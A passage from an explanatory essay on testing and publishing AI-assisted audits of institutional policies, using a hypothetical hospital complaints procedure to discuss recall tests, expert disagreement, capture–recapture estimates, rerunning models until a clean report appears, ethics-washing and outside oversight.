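None of the models' reports mentioned the environmental impact of the AI tools or whether the project legally counted as research on human subjects. GPT-4o identified bias in the choice of subjects in every run, but Claude never did, so a hospital using only Claude would not have discovered the omission by running it again. Every report listed six to nine issues, which Hey and colleagues suspect reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal itself. A model auditing a procedure may likewise list seven or eight conflicts whether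 the procedure contains two or 20.

### Past decisions as an answer key

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a model tailored to a single ethics committee. Developers would train it on the research ethics literature and then on the committee's own policies and past decisions, and let it look up relevant documents while it writes. Before deployment, they would test it on benchmark tasks, compare its reasoning with past decisions on similar cases, and ask committee members and lawyers to assess it. After deployment, regular audits would compare its first opinion with the committee's final decision, and developers would train it further on the differences. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report no test results and call for pilot studies.

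Past decisions are convenient to test against, but they can be wrong. The hospital has already approved R3 and R4, so a test against its record would count both findings as false alarms. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that such data may carry old blind spots into the model. Grohmann adds that a committee biased against interviews and fieldwork would pass that bias on to the model. Joel Seah, who co-wrote the proposal with Porsdam Mann, said in an interview that committees should be free to disregard earlier decisions they now think mistaken, and should check their records for bias.

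In the later audits, the committee's decisions may move towards the model's opinion if it reads that opinion before deciding. Agreement would then rise even if neither the committee nor the model had improved. To keep the comparison fair, the committee would have to decide some cases without seeing the model's opinion.

Committees may also be poorly placed to check a model. Seah told Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, that many have no ethicist or moral philosopher, whereas a doctor using a diagnostic tool has the training to question it. He also said committees were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews. According to *Proceedings from the CIHLMU 2025 symposium*, Mozambique's national committee uses AI for administrative screening, to pick out incomplete submissions and possible ethical risks, but its members still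 meet in person to discuss paper copies.

*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* argues more broadly that human error does not justify adding a tool that errs in new ways. Committees make mistakes too, but their members work under professional norms and can be held responsible. A test should therefore record which conflicts the model misses as well as how many. If the model misses as many conflicts as the hospital's staff do, but the ones it misses are in rules that conceal harm from patients, the hospital is worse off.

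### When the experts disagree

Disagreement between experts is normal, even when they have the same documents and guidance. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes an attempt to get approval across Europe for one study of the genetics of sepsis. Hospitals in three countries reached inconsistent decisions, and one country allowed none of its citizens to take part. Italy and Israel had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently and only some approved the study. Ireland has about 32 ethics committees, and *The Irish Trainee Emergency Research Network (ITERN)* reports that one may reject a study that another has approved.

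To measure this variation, England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 committees, sometimes gives several of them the same project and compares the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, propose a consistency score for these exercises, the ratio of the main themes to all the themes the committees raised. The score is higher when the committees raise the same few concerns than when each raises its own.

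Some of the variation may come from an unclear task. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* cites a small American study in which committee members were unsure what they were supposed to assess. The hospital's experts should therefore use the same audit standard as the model.

When the experts still disagree, a majority vote would hide the reason. Suppose two of three experts report R4 as a conflict and the third doesn't. If she thinks running a ward is not a "personal stake" in a complaint about it, the definition of fairness needs another sentence to settle the point. If she assumes someone outside the ward draws up the rota, the experts need to check who does. If she agrees that R4 is unfair but thinks a two-week delay would be worse, she sees the same conflict but weighs it differently, and the board has to decide which matters more.

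The hospital can then score the model separately on the findings that remain in dispute. If the experts have an average kappa of 0.45 with one another and the model has 0.42 with them, the model agrees with the experts about as much as they agree with each other. If the model's kappa were 0.15, that would mean it is applying a different standard.

Leaving out the disputed findings would make the test too easy. In Hey's study, every model report included the three issues that both ethicists raised, but the nine issues that only one ethicist raised appeared in an average of 34% of the reports. Both models would have had perfect recall on a test that used only the unanimous findings.

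### Estimating what everyone missed

Two independent lists of conflicts can also give a rough estimate of how many are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Say the model finds 30 real conflicts and a panel working independently finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The model has found 12 of the panel's 20, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all the conflicts, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 of them:

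estimated total = model's conflicts × panel's conflicts ÷ conflicts on both lists = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

conflicts found = 30 + 20 − 12 = 38

conflicts still unfound = 50 − 38 = 12

The method assumes that a conflict on the panel's list is no more likely than any other to be on the model's list. That is usually false, because some conflicts are easier for everyone to find, as the results from Hey's study suggest. The same two lists could easily come from a hospital with 70 conflicts:

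| | Number | Model finds | Panel finds | Both find | Nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy conflicts | 30 | 22 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Hard conflicts | 40 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 28 |
| All conflicts | 70 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 32 |

Within each row, the model's and the panel's findings are independent. The panel finds half of all the easy conflicts and half of the 22 easy ones that the model found. But the two lists overlap mostly on easy conflicts, so the model seems to have found 60% of all conflicts when it really found 43%. The formula therefore gives 12 unfound conflicts when there are really 32. The estimate would fall further if the panel saw the model's findings first, because reviewers tend to stay with the places a list mentions.

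The estimate can also be too high. If the model is good at finding contradictions between documents and the panel is good at finding rules like R3, their lists will overlap very little. Calculating the estimate separately for each kind of conflict reduces both problems, though each calculation then uses fewer findings. The hospital also has to remove false alarms before calculating the estimate. If the model's list contained ten more findings, all false alarms, the estimate would rise from 50 to 67.

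The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. Hey's two ethicists raised five and ten issues and shared three, which gives an estimate of 5 × 10 ÷ 3, or about 17 issues. Together they had found 12, and the models later brought the total to 15, so the estimate was reasonable. But it would have been 25 if they had shared two issues and 12.5 if they had shared four. Somebody also has to decide what counts as the same issue. If the model and the panel flag R4 for different reasons, the two findings do not match.

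### Complaints, appeals and incidents

The hospital can also check the audit against later events, without relying on anyone's opinion of the text, by auditing the procedure as it stood two years ago and comparing the findings with what happened afterwards. Suppose it upheld 60 complaints about its handling of earlier complaints, of which 24 arose from a written rule and the rest from staff ignoring the rules. If the audit flagged the rule behind 18 of the 24, it would have caught 75% of the complaints that an audit of the text could catch.

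Research ethics offers little experience with testing against outcomes. The audits that Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose compare the model's output with the committee's decisions, not with what happened to the participants. In the interview, Seah asked how often anyone has traced harm to a participant back to a committee's decision, but gave no figure.

A complaints procedure is especially awkward to test because R3 prevents the complaints that would reveal it. The bus driver who cannot reach the desk doesn't appear in the records, so a low number of complaints may look like success. The hospital could instead use its incident reports to work out what share of harmed patients complained. If retired patients complain three times as often as patients of working age after similar incidents, R3 is a likely cause, though not the only possible one.

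Appeals have the same problem, since a patient who fears the ward manager may not appeal either. To check R4, the hospital could have an outsider reinvestigate a random sample of closed complaints without seeing the manager's conclusion. If the outsider upholds many more of them than the managers did, patients are probably not getting a fair hearing under R4. To check R1 and R2, the hospital only has to count the days between each incident and the first conversation with the patient, and the number of legal reviews still open on day 10.

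A bad outcome can expose a rule that the audit wrongly passed, but the absence of bad outcomes is much weaker evidence that the audit was right. Staff may be working around the rule, or the hospital may have been lucky. Serious incidents are also rare, so checking the audit against outcomes can take years and cannot replace the tests before deployment.

### A minimum test plan

1. **Fix what is being tested.** The hospital settles on the model version, prompt and audit standard, using practice examples that it keeps out of the test.
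2. **Plant 60 conflicts.** Staff and former patients write 20 of each kind, with a harmless twin for each. At least half of the contradictions should be between two documents.
3. **Audit ten real procedures twice.** The model produces one set of findings. An ethicist, a complaints officer and a former patient each produce another, without seeing the model's or each other's.
4. **Judge the findings blind.** Somebody else mixes the lists and puts them into the same format. Two people who do not know where each finding came from then decide whether it is real.
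5. **Repeat the model's audit.** Five runs, with the prompt worded differently each time, show which findings depend on chance or wording.
6. **Calculate the results.** These are recall and precision with their intervals, the agreement between experts, and an estimate of what everyone missed, with separate figures for each kind of conflict where the numbers allow.
7. **Check again after six months** against complaints, appeals and incidents.

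The third step takes the most time. At three hours per procedure, three people need 90 hours, which is ten weeks' work for a hospital ethics programme with nine hours a week. A smaller hospital could share the planted conflicts and the expert panel with others that have similar policies.

The board should decide which results would stop deployment before it sees any. No study provides the right thresholds, but these are reasonable ones for a model that is to be the first reader:

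- **It finds fewer than 15 of the 20 planted conflicts of any kind.** Even 15 gives an interval of 53% to 89%. With 14, the hospital could not rule out that the model misses half.
- **It flags more than a quarter of the harmless twins.** Staff would spend much of their time dismissing false alarms, or stop reading carefully.
- **It misses a conflict in most runs that all three reviewers found and graded as serious.** A good average does not make up for a rule that keeps harmed patients from complaining.
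- **One of the reviewers, working alone, finds more real conflicts than the model does.** The hospital would do better to give that person the time.
- **More than one finding in 50 quotes words that are not in the policy.** A simple text search can check this.

A model that fails on only one kind of conflict can still be the first reader for the others, while one that fails more widely may be useful as a second reader. The hospital should suspend the model if a serious incident results from a written rule that the audit passed, at least until someone works out why the audit passed it. The hospital should also repeat the planted tests with new conflicts whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the audit standard.

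## Publishing and acting on an audit without ethics-washing

A hospital can pass every test of its audit and still change nothing. It can run the model, publish a report on its commitment to openness and fairness, and leave R3 and R4 as they were. This is ethics-washing, which means using the appearance of ethical scrutiny to avoid change. A language model makes this easier because the audit now takes only an afternoon.

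### Where the terms come from

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that companies and governments offered ethics as a soft alternative to regulation. He describes a conference panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She took no responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead.

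Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, distinguishes several kinds of misconduct that often occur together. "Ethics shopping" means picking whichever principles justify what an organisation already does. "Bluewashing", his name for ethics-washing, means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is, which often costs much less than solving the problem. "Ethics lobbying" means using voluntary ethics to delay or avoid a necessary law. A group of hospitals would be doing this if it cited its value audits to argue against a legal duty to inform harmed patients.

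Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use the narrower term "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argue that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance and lets an organisation take credit for work it has not done.

These criticisms can go too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns that people who have seen enough ethics-washing start to dismiss moral philosophy as public relations or ivory-tower talk. She defends it as a way of questioning any practice, including those of the company that pays for it. At the hospital, a nurse who assumes that every audit is a whitewash will ignore the finding about R4, even though it is correct and she could use it.

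The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI show how hard it can be to tell ethics-washing from a sincere effort. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the 52-member group that wrote them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were responsible for defining uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The final text had no such red lines, which AlgorithmWatch attributes to industry lobbying. In a commentary that appears as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. Floridi, a member of the same group, welcomed them because a public standard would make it harder for companies to pick whichever principles suited them. Both can be right, because a compromised document may still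 give outsiders a standard to hold an institution to.

### Narrow scope and lenient standards

The easiest way to get a clean report is to leave things out of the audit. If R2 is in the legal department's policy and the audit covers only the complaints procedure, the contradiction with R1 won't appear in the report. The hospital can then truthfully announce that the model found no contradictions in its complaints procedure. It could also audit the maternity ward, which is in the newspapers, and skip the dementia ward, whose patients rarely complain. Floridi calls this "ethics shirking", doing less ethical work where it seems to bring a lower return.

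A lenient standard has the same effect, since R4 passes if the definition of fairness leaves out personal stakes.

A review can also apply a one-sided standard openly. In 2025 Virginia used AI to look for regulations with high costs and low benefits, overlapping rules, and requirements stricter than those in other states. Bull, who oversaw the project as director of the state's regulatory office, describes it in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*. A first cost-benefit analysis of a rule took about 20 seconds, and a more thorough one that searched the web for studies took 15 to 20 minutes. When the tool found no source, it made a guess and disclosed this. Officials made the final decisions.

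Virginia was open about wanting fewer rules, so this was not ethics-washing. But Bull's example covers only rules that may be too strict. If Wyoming requires half as many training hours for a profession, with no evidence of poor results, Virginia should ask whether its own requirement is too high. A hospital that audited its procedures this way might flag R1, which takes staff time, and pass R3, which saves it.

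The published results also make the AI's contribution hard to judge. Bull reports that Virginia streamlined over 35% of its regulatory requirements and saves $1.4 billion a year, and the state's Office of Regulatory Management gives similar totals. But those totals cover four years, and the AI project began only after the state had reached its first target of 25%. Bull does not say how many suggestions the AI made or what share officials rejected. If a hospital published only the number of rules it had changed, its patients could not judge the audit either.

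### Running the audit until it comes out clean

Because a model's answers vary, anyone who dislikes a report can ask for another. Suppose that a serious finding about R4 appears in 70% of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of five runs misses it is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

A manager who reran the audit until R4 disappeared would need three or four runs on average. If he publishes only the last one, every sentence in it may be true, but readers won't know that R4 appeared in the earlier runs.

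The remedy is to pool the runs, which means keeping every finding that appears in any of them. The chance that five pooled runs include the finding about R4 is:

1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998

Pooling results across runs also collects false alarms. The table compares four ways of publishing the results, for the real finding and for a false alarm that appears in 10% of runs.

| What the hospital publishes | Chance that the real finding is in the report | Chance that the false alarm is |
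|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 10% |
| The run that suits it best, out of five | 17% | 0.001% |
| Findings from at least three of five runs | 84% | 0.9% |
| Findings from any of five runs | 99.8% | 41% |

The majority rule in the third row produces a tidy report but drops a serious conflict about one time in six. The hospital should give its reviewers the full pool and let them remove the false alarms.

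A procedure with several serious conflicts is less likely to get a clean report by luck. If it has three, and each appears independently in 70% of runs, a single run misses all three 2.7% of the time. The chance of at least one clean report is 13% in five runs and about 75% in fifty. Comparing one police procedure with two others costs $1.60 a run, so fifty runs would cost $80.

Real runs are not fully independent, because they share a model, a prompt and a copy of the policy. In the extreme case, 70% of the possible wordings of the prompt reveal the problem with R4 every time and the other 30% never do. Five runs with one wording then catch it 70% of the time, which is no better than a single run. That case is plausible, given how much rewording changed the models' choices in Libert and colleagues' dilemmas. Sensitivity to wording also gives the dishonest manager a better method than rerunning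 the same prompt, because he can keep rewording it until he finds a version that never reveals the problem with R4.

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, recommends that government agencies put the same question to a model more than once, or with slightly different instructions, and be more confident when the answers agree. This helps catch random errors, but not a blind spot that all the runs share. The hospital should therefore pool runs with different wordings, preferably from more than one model, and fix the wordings and the number of runs before seeing any results.

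### Rewriting the text for the model

The hospital can also change the document without changing what happens on the ward. R4 could become "A suitably impartial manager investigates each complaint without delay." The model would probably not flag this version. But on a Sunday night, the only manager available may be the one who drew up the rota, and she will investigate as before. R3 could become "Patients may complain by any convenient means", while the hospital gives them an email address that nobody reads.

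Ethics-washing can happen without anyone intending it. If every draft policy goes through the model before approval, staff will learn which phrases it flags and stop using them.

For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which values they would encourage when advising someone, then had them write the advice. The advice often failed to match those values. Of the two main repairs the researchers tried, rewriting the finished advice brought larger and more reliable gains than correcting the model's reasoning before it wrote. But the system that guided the rewriting used the same kind of model judge that scored the results, and this judge agreed only moderately well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62). Some of the gain may therefore come from advice that suits the judge. The same problem arises if the hospital revises a policy with one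 model and then audits it with the same model.

Better wording has some value even if practice lags behind. A patient whose complaint goes to the wrong manager can quote the new R4 in an appeal, while the old rule had nothing she could use. The hospital does harm if it reports the conflict as solved when practice hasn't changed.

A small check of practice can prevent that. Someone can email a test complaint on a Saturday evening and wait for the reply. For R4, an auditor can pull 20 closed complaints at random and look at who investigated each one. If staff ignored the new rule in a tenth of all cases, the chance of finding at least one breach among the 20 would be:

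1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

At a fifth of cases, it would be 99%. Twenty files are about a day's work.

### Legal risks for American agencies

A public body may also have to defend its use of a model in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American federal agencies must use reasoned decision-making when they write or repeal rules. Courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, warns that a judge may be unable to find that connection if a model did part of the work and nobody knows how it reached its answer. Former federal officials gave Bloomberg a similar warning in August 2026, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).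 The agencies they had in mind mostly use AI to sort public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, has a tool that classifies commenters by whether they support or oppose a proposed rule.

These are predictions by lawyers and officials, and the risk probably depends on what the agency does with the model's output. An official has her own reason for a decision if she reads R1 and R2 side by side and writes down why they conflict, however the model found the pair, but not if she repeals a rule because the model graded it "serious".

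The government's review of humanities grants in 2025 was closer to the second case. Staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting unit behind the veterans' contracts review, asked ChatGPT whether each grant counted as a diversity programme and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. The public learned of this through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. Ben Zipperer, an economist who spoke at the same event as McFerran, worries that AI will give officials a "social veneer" for service cuts they already want to make.

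Agencies may not be able to get the information that a court would want. According to an article on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, agencies need at least to know how a model was trained, so that a court can assess whether improper factors influenced it. The usual procurement rules for commercial AI are badly suited to obtaining that information.

The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises on administrative procedure. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023) supports agencies using algorithms to search their existing rules for outdated or redundant provisions, wrong cross-references and overlaps. It makes no recommendation on harder tasks, such as identifying rules that an agency should change to serve a statute's goals better, because the risks and benefits were still unclear. R1 and R2 would fall roughly within its advice, while R3 and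 R4 would not. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but finding an overlap is still a different task from judging how well a rule serves its purpose.

A private hospital is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act. Its patients may still sue, and a lawyer would ask the same questions about why the board kept R4.

### Six commitments

The hospital can make ethics-washing harder with six commitments. Most of the support for them is argument and professional guidance, so they are sensible precautions but have not been proven to work.

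The hospital publishes the definitions, the list of policies and the thresholds for each grade before the first run. Wagner's six minimum criteria for serious ethical work include a stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing some values over others, and a statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with the law. If R2 is illegal, the hospital must not present it as a trade-off between openness and caution.

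Auditors should keep a log of every run. The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors* (August 2026) tells them to keep their prompts, document how they checked the output, separate the AI's analysis from their own conclusions and, where appropriate, disclose that they used AI. Ascher adds that whoever reviews the output should see the prompts, since a leading question may have produced the answer. To stop people from deleting awkward runs, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log in which any later change is detectable. Such logs commonly give each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone removes a run, the next entry's code no longer matches. The log also records model versions, approvals and waivers, with the names of the people responsible. Because the log cannot record a rehearsal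 on somebody's private account, an outsider should write some of the prompts, and staff should not see them before the official runs.

**A named person should sign the audit.** Floridi traces ethics shirking to unclear responsibility, and a model is easy to blame. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) similarly argues that critics of AI can use their criticism to obscure people's own responsibility for the values in these systems. A board that says "the AI passed it" or "the AI got it wrong" may be avoiding a question about R4. The signer should have the power to change the rule, which excludes the complaints officer. The signature should cover what the audit left out as well as what it found.

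**The hospital should answer each finding in writing.** It may change the rule, keep it and explain why, or reject the finding as a false alarm. Keeping R4 for the sake of speed is a legitimate answer if the board gives that reason in public. People have to write these answers, so two of the IIA's sample prompts are bad examples to follow. One has the AI draft management's action plan for each finding. The other asks for a summary in a "professional, confident tone" that ends with management's commitment to fix the problems, and a model will write that ending whether or not management has committed to anything. Answers also take time, and Ascher argues that an agency should produce no more AI output than its staff can properly review. A hospital with a small staff should audit three policies and answer every finding before starting the next three.

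Wagner's criteria include independent outside oversight. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that policies for auditing algorithms have neglected the lesson from other fields that third parties need to be able to take part effectively. For a value audit, outsiders need the policies, the standard, the prompts and the log, with patients' details removed. They can then repeat the audit for a few dollars.

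The published report should include the test email and the 20 files, which check practice, alongside the findings about the text. The hospital should repeat both checks after it changes a rule.

The public record could look like this, with invented entries from five runs:

| Finding | Runs | Hospital's answer | Who is responsible | Check of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 contradict each other | 5 of 5 | Changed. Staff tell the patient by day 10, even if the review is still open. | Legal director | Days from each incident to the first conversation |
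| R3 conflicts with fairness | 5 of 5 | Changed. The hospital accepts complaints by email, post and telephone. | Head of complaints | Test complaint on a Saturday |
| R4 conflicts with fairness but gains speed | 4 of 5 | Partly kept. Another manager investigates if the complaint concerns the ward manager's own decisions. | Chief nurse | 20 closed complaints |
| R1 is unfair to patients who have not come to harm | 1 of 5 | Rejected. R1 affects neither the effort of complaining nor the choice of investigator. | Head of complaints | None |

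The rejected finding stays in the record so that a reader can disagree with the rejection. The "4 of 5" also matters because it shows that a single run could have missed R4.

### Audits by outsiders

All of these commitments depend on the hospital's willingness to make them, and the worst institutions will not. But although the low cost of an audit makes a sham one easy, it also lets other people do a real one. A patients' group can give a published complaints procedure to a model without asking for permission. A union can audit a disciplinary code that management has never reviewed, and union members know whether anyone follows the code. The institution does not control these audits, so it cannot narrow their scope or choose the definition of fairness they use.

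In *System Values Analysis Tool*, Hawkins describes a version of ChatGPT set up to audit institutions for value conflicts. The user names an institution and one aspect of it, such as automated debt collection by Australia's welfare agency. The tool searches the web, compares the institution's stated values with its reported behaviour, and lists the gaps. Unlike an audit of a policy's text, this covers what the institution does, though only as the press and official websites describe it. Hawkins warns that the loudest accounts dominate the search results and that the tool's proposed remedies are mostly unhelpful. The tool is also designed to look for misalignment, so it may exaggerate what it finds. He recommends it only as a first pass.

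An outside campaigner who wants a scandal can also cheat by rerunning the model until it reports one. In fifty runs, the false alarm from the table has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once. A critic's audit therefore needs a published log as much as the hospital's does.

The greater obstacle is access. If R2 is in an internal legal policy, an outsider will see only R1 and may praise the hospital for its openness. Freedom-of-information laws can help with public bodies. In a separate article, Ascher suggests that people in the United States use the public comment process to ask agencies how they used AI on a proposed rule. An agency probably has to give a reasoned response to comments that make a legal and policy case for disclosure, even if it does not have to disclose everything.

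An institution that invites outside findings may receive hundreds, many of them written by models and wrong. The hospital could reasonably answer only those that quote a rule and explain who is worse off because of it. The bus driver could meet that requirement in two sentences, as long as the hospital lets her email them.
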